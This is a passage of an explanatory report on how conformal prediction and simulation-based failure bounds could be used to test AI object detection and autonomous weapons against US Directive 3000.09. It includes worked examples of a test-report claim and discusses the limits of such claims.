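Separate thresholds can't correct for a difference between the simulator and the sensor. In Dolgov's spacecraft tests, calibrating each distance separately would have evened out coverage between near and far targets in the renderings, but the thresholds would still have been far too low for distant targets in the sunlamp photographs.

A guarantee for a named group may not hold for every subgroup within it. For example, a guarantee for white pickup trucks averages over trucks carrying farmers and trucks carrying fighters. If the system confuses the two, a guarantee protects the farmers only if someone has listed them as a separate group and collected enough correctly labeled examples.

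## Defence uses so far and what weapons-testing rules require

Armed forces have published little about conformal methods. Two public studies, one British and one American, concern finding and recognising objects in images. Neither study bounds the failure probability of a whole engagement or calibrates on simulated data alone.

### Finding objects in satellite and drone images

In August 2024, UK Space Command launched Tyche, a 150-kilogram satellite that photographs and films the Earth's surface by day. Its bandwidth for sending images to the ground is limited, so it processes some of them in orbit. In a study for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) tested conformal risk control on object detectors with this satellite in mind.

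They used two collections of real images. One contains satellite pictures with a resolution of 3.5 metres, in which a tank is about two pixels long. The other contains drone pictures of objects floating on water. They trained a separate detector for each collection, using a small version of the YOLO network that can run on a light satellite.

YOLO proposes thousands of boxes per image, scores each one, and discards those that score below a cut-off. Copley and colleagues chose the cut-off with conformal risk control instead of using the default. This works only if the initial boxes include every object of interest, which Copley and colleagues assume. They controlled both miscoverage, a loss that treats a miss as all or nothing, and the false negative rate, the share of real objects that the detector fails to report.

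The target error rates were 50, 40 and 30 percent for the satellite images and 30, 20 and 10 percent for the drone images. These detectors are meant to direct an analyst's attention, and such rates would be far too high for releasing a weapon. Copley and colleagues explain that missed objects are generally the most serious errors in intelligence work, but that too many false detections frustrate the analyst. Both detectors also gave some real objects scores close to zero. A cut-off low enough to keep those objects would probably also let through a great many false detections, so a much lower target might be of little use.

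A second application enlarged the satellite detector's boxes to contain the whole object, with a target error rate of 20 percent. Many boxes hardly changed, although a poor detector can need much larger ones. The two guarantees have to be read together, because if the detector misses 30 percent of objects and 20 percent of the boxes around the rest cut off part of the object, only 56 percent of all objects end up fully inside a box.

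Copley and colleagues do not report setting a threshold on one collection and testing it on the other. Calibration and test images apparently came from the same collection each time, so the study does not measure how well a threshold works when the sensor or place changes. They also do not explain in their slides how they divided the images. Neighbouring drone frames can show the same objects, so a random split of frames would make the test easier than testing on a new flight.

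Copley and colleagues propose using the method in the verification and validation procedures for approving models for operational use. An approving officer could set a maximum miss rate and check whether the detector achieves it with a manageable number of false boxes. They plan to make the method one tool within a wider assurance framework, and to monitor satellite data for drift that should prompt retraining.

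### Radar targets with little measured data

In the American study, Chakravarthy and colleagues used transfer learning to train classifiers for synthetic aperture radar. In transfer learning, a network learns from plentiful data and then adapts to a task with little data. The researchers used a small amount of measured radar data for both training and calibration. They adjusted the classifier's confidence estimates and used them to build prediction sets with a chosen error rate.

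The paper also considers open-set problems, in which a target may belong to none of the known classes. This is closer to combat than a test with a fixed list of vehicles. The abstract does not identify the source of the test images, which may have come from the same collection as the calibration images. If they did, the guarantee applies to further images from that collection and may not hold for another radar or another enemy's vehicles.

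Later defence-funded research includes the 2026 work on pseudo-calibration by Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, but it used no military images.

### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. It exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an American equivalent of Tyche.

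The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon could not meet the requirement simply by never firing.

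The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level or for sufficient confidence. It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security think tank, points out that the wording used to be "ensure" and calls the new version a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work. But "confidence" in the directive has its everyday meaning, so a programme could claim it without calculating anything.

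The directive mentions simulation mainly as a way to retest software. After initial operational testing, programmes must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features, using modelling and simulation "whenever feasible". The directive does not specify how closely the simulation must match combat.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Department of Defense, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Any of these changes could invalidate a statistical bound, so the list is a good starting point for deciding when a bound should lapse. Before fielding, the officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the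 way the weapon is used. The alarms that detect distribution shift could provide part of that monitoring.

The same officials must verify that the developer can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement makes bounds harder to use, because each new version of the software needs new runs. A programme that expects to update a classifier every week needs a simulator that can complete the whole test in less than a week. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the directive's general testing requirements.

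These provisions come from the January 2023 text, which may since have changed. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that the Trump administration had given the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" schedule and asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the 90 days ended by mid-September. Anyone preparing a test report should check the official list of directives for a newer version.

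### What accrediting a simulator can establish

More detailed rules are in the manuals for operational testing, which examines how a system performs in realistic use. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists a general instruction and five manuals. One manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), sets out procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Another covers the verification, validation and accreditation of models and simulations.

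The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that guide development. In September 2025 the department completed a second guidebook, for autonomous systems, which lists Directive 3000.09 and its instruction on simulation, 5000.61, among the relevant policies (Department of Defense, 2025).

Verification checks that a simulator does what its designers specified. Validation checks how well it represents the real world for a particular use, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use. Accreditation does not provide the shift margin ε needed to bound the probability of failure. A simulator that is good enough for training drone pilots may also be too crude for estimating how often a classifier mistakes a bus for a tank.

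The independence of the runs is the easiest assumption to support. An inspector can read the code and logs to confirm that the simulator reset before each run, drew a new scenario and new noise, and used software that the developer had frozen beforehand. The inspector can also check that 3,000 runs are not 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each.

Evidence on scenario frequencies is usually weaker. Flight logs can show how often drones flew at dusk or saw vehicles at two kilometres, and intelligence reports can suggest which vehicles an enemy owns. The accreditation file can therefore provide evidence for the mix of conditions in a past campaign, but not for the conditions an adaptive enemy will create in the next one.

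Sensor fidelity is even harder to establish. Engineers can photograph a test vehicle, simulate the same view and compare brightness, noise and contrast. Close agreement is encouraging, but a bound requires the classifier to fail about equally often on both kinds of image, and this can vary between classifiers. In Dolgov's spacecraft tests, coverage on photographs fell as accuracy on renderings rose, so a simulator accredited with one classifier may be inadequate for a later, more accurate one.

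An accreditation file cannot show how common unknown vehicle types will be or whether the enemy will invent a new countermeasure, so testers have to state their assumptions about both in the test report.

### A bound written for a test report

Suppose a developer tests a drone under 20 conditions, including kinds of smoke, jamming and camouflage that the enemy is known to use. A statement in the test report could read:

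> A failure is the release of a weapon at a vehicle outside the classes that the commander authorised. In simulation, the failure probability of software version 4.2 is at most 0.10 percent per engagement under every condition in Annex A, with 95 percent confidence. The developer froze the software and then ran 3,000 independent engagements under each of the 20 conditions, with no failures. In combat, the failure probability is at most 0.80 percent per engagement, with the same confidence, provided that (a) failures under each listed condition are at most three times as common as in simulation, and (b) at most 0.5 percent of engagements take place outside the listed conditions. No live trials have confirmed (a) or (b). The combat figure is an average over engagements and does not limit the number of failures in one campaign. The claim lapses if anyone changes the software or the sensor, if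 the shift monitor raises an alarm, or if units confirm an enemy countermeasure that is not in Annex A.

Under (a), the 0.10 percent from simulation becomes 0.30 percent. Counting every engagement outside the list as a failure adds 0.5 percentage points, for a total of 0.80 percent.

The separate runs for each condition are a response to the directive's "adaptive adversaries", since the resulting bound holds for any mixture of the 20 conditions. Annex A would still need to specify the mix of ranges, vehicle types and backgrounds within each condition, because the bound averages over those. An enemy who introduces a new countermeasure can also exceed the 0.5 percent quickly, because they will soon reuse one that works. The claim therefore ends at the first confirmed use of a new countermeasure.

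The definition of failure in this statement is narrower than the directive's "unintended engagement", which includes unacceptable collateral damage. A simulator can record that the drone fired at a bus, but it can't easily score 60,000 runs for whether damage near a correctly identified tank is acceptable. That depends on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The report would have to deal with collateral damage separately.

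Even the narrower failure can be hard to score. Just Security describes a commander who sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. Under the current definitions, it is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks. Until someone decides, the developer can't tell whether an attack on one of those tanks counts as a success or a failure, and two developers could report different failure rates for identical behaviour.

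The statement also omits the human operator. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A bound from simulations without an operator describes only what the drone would do if nobody intervened. Including real operators in the simulations would take 1,000 hours at one minute per run, and people who approve simulated attacks all day may not behave as they would in combat.

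### The value and danger of a precise number

The best argument for writing such a claim is that officials approve weapons on simulated evidence anyway. If a report only expresses "sufficient confidence", a reviewer has little to disagree with. With this claim, an officer who thinks real smoke could make failures ten times as common as in simulation can replace the three in (a) with ten and get 1.5 percent. The officer doesn't need access to the developer's network or knowledge of how it works.

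A written claim also makes later decisions easier. If a new jammer appears at the front, the claim lapses, so nobody has to argue about whether the old test still applies. The developer then knows what to add to Annex A and how many runs to repeat.

People may remember the number without its conditions. Only 0.10 percentage points of the 0.80 percent bound come from test results, and the rest comes from (a) and (b), which are judgements. If failures under the listed conditions were 30 times as common in combat, the bound would have to be 3.5 percent, but the simulated results would not change. A briefing slide that quoted "0.10 percent with 95 percent confidence" would be accurate for the simulator but could greatly understate the weapon's failure rate in combat.

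More simulation can make this worse. If the developer runs ten times as many simulations and still sees no failures, the combat figure falls to 0.53 percent, although the developer has learned nothing about (a) or (b). Developers under pressure to finish quickly will be tempted to lower the figure this way.

Supporting the two assumptions takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that the real failure probability is at most 0.30 percent under every condition, the developer would need 998 live trials without a failure under each, or nearly 20,000 in total. Those trials would make the simulated runs unnecessary. Supporting (b) requires 598 randomly chosen combat engagements, all within the listed conditions, which the developer can collect only after the drone is in use.

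Leaving the number out of the report would not remove the problem, because a verbal rating such as "low risk" depends on the same assumptions and makes them harder to see. It is safer to print the combat figure first, with (a) and (b) in the same sentence, and to leave the simulated figure out of summaries. Reviewers should also ignore small differences between bounds. A drone with a bound of 0.7 percent isn't demonstrably safer than one with 0.8 percent when most of both figures is a guess about the enemy and the sensor.
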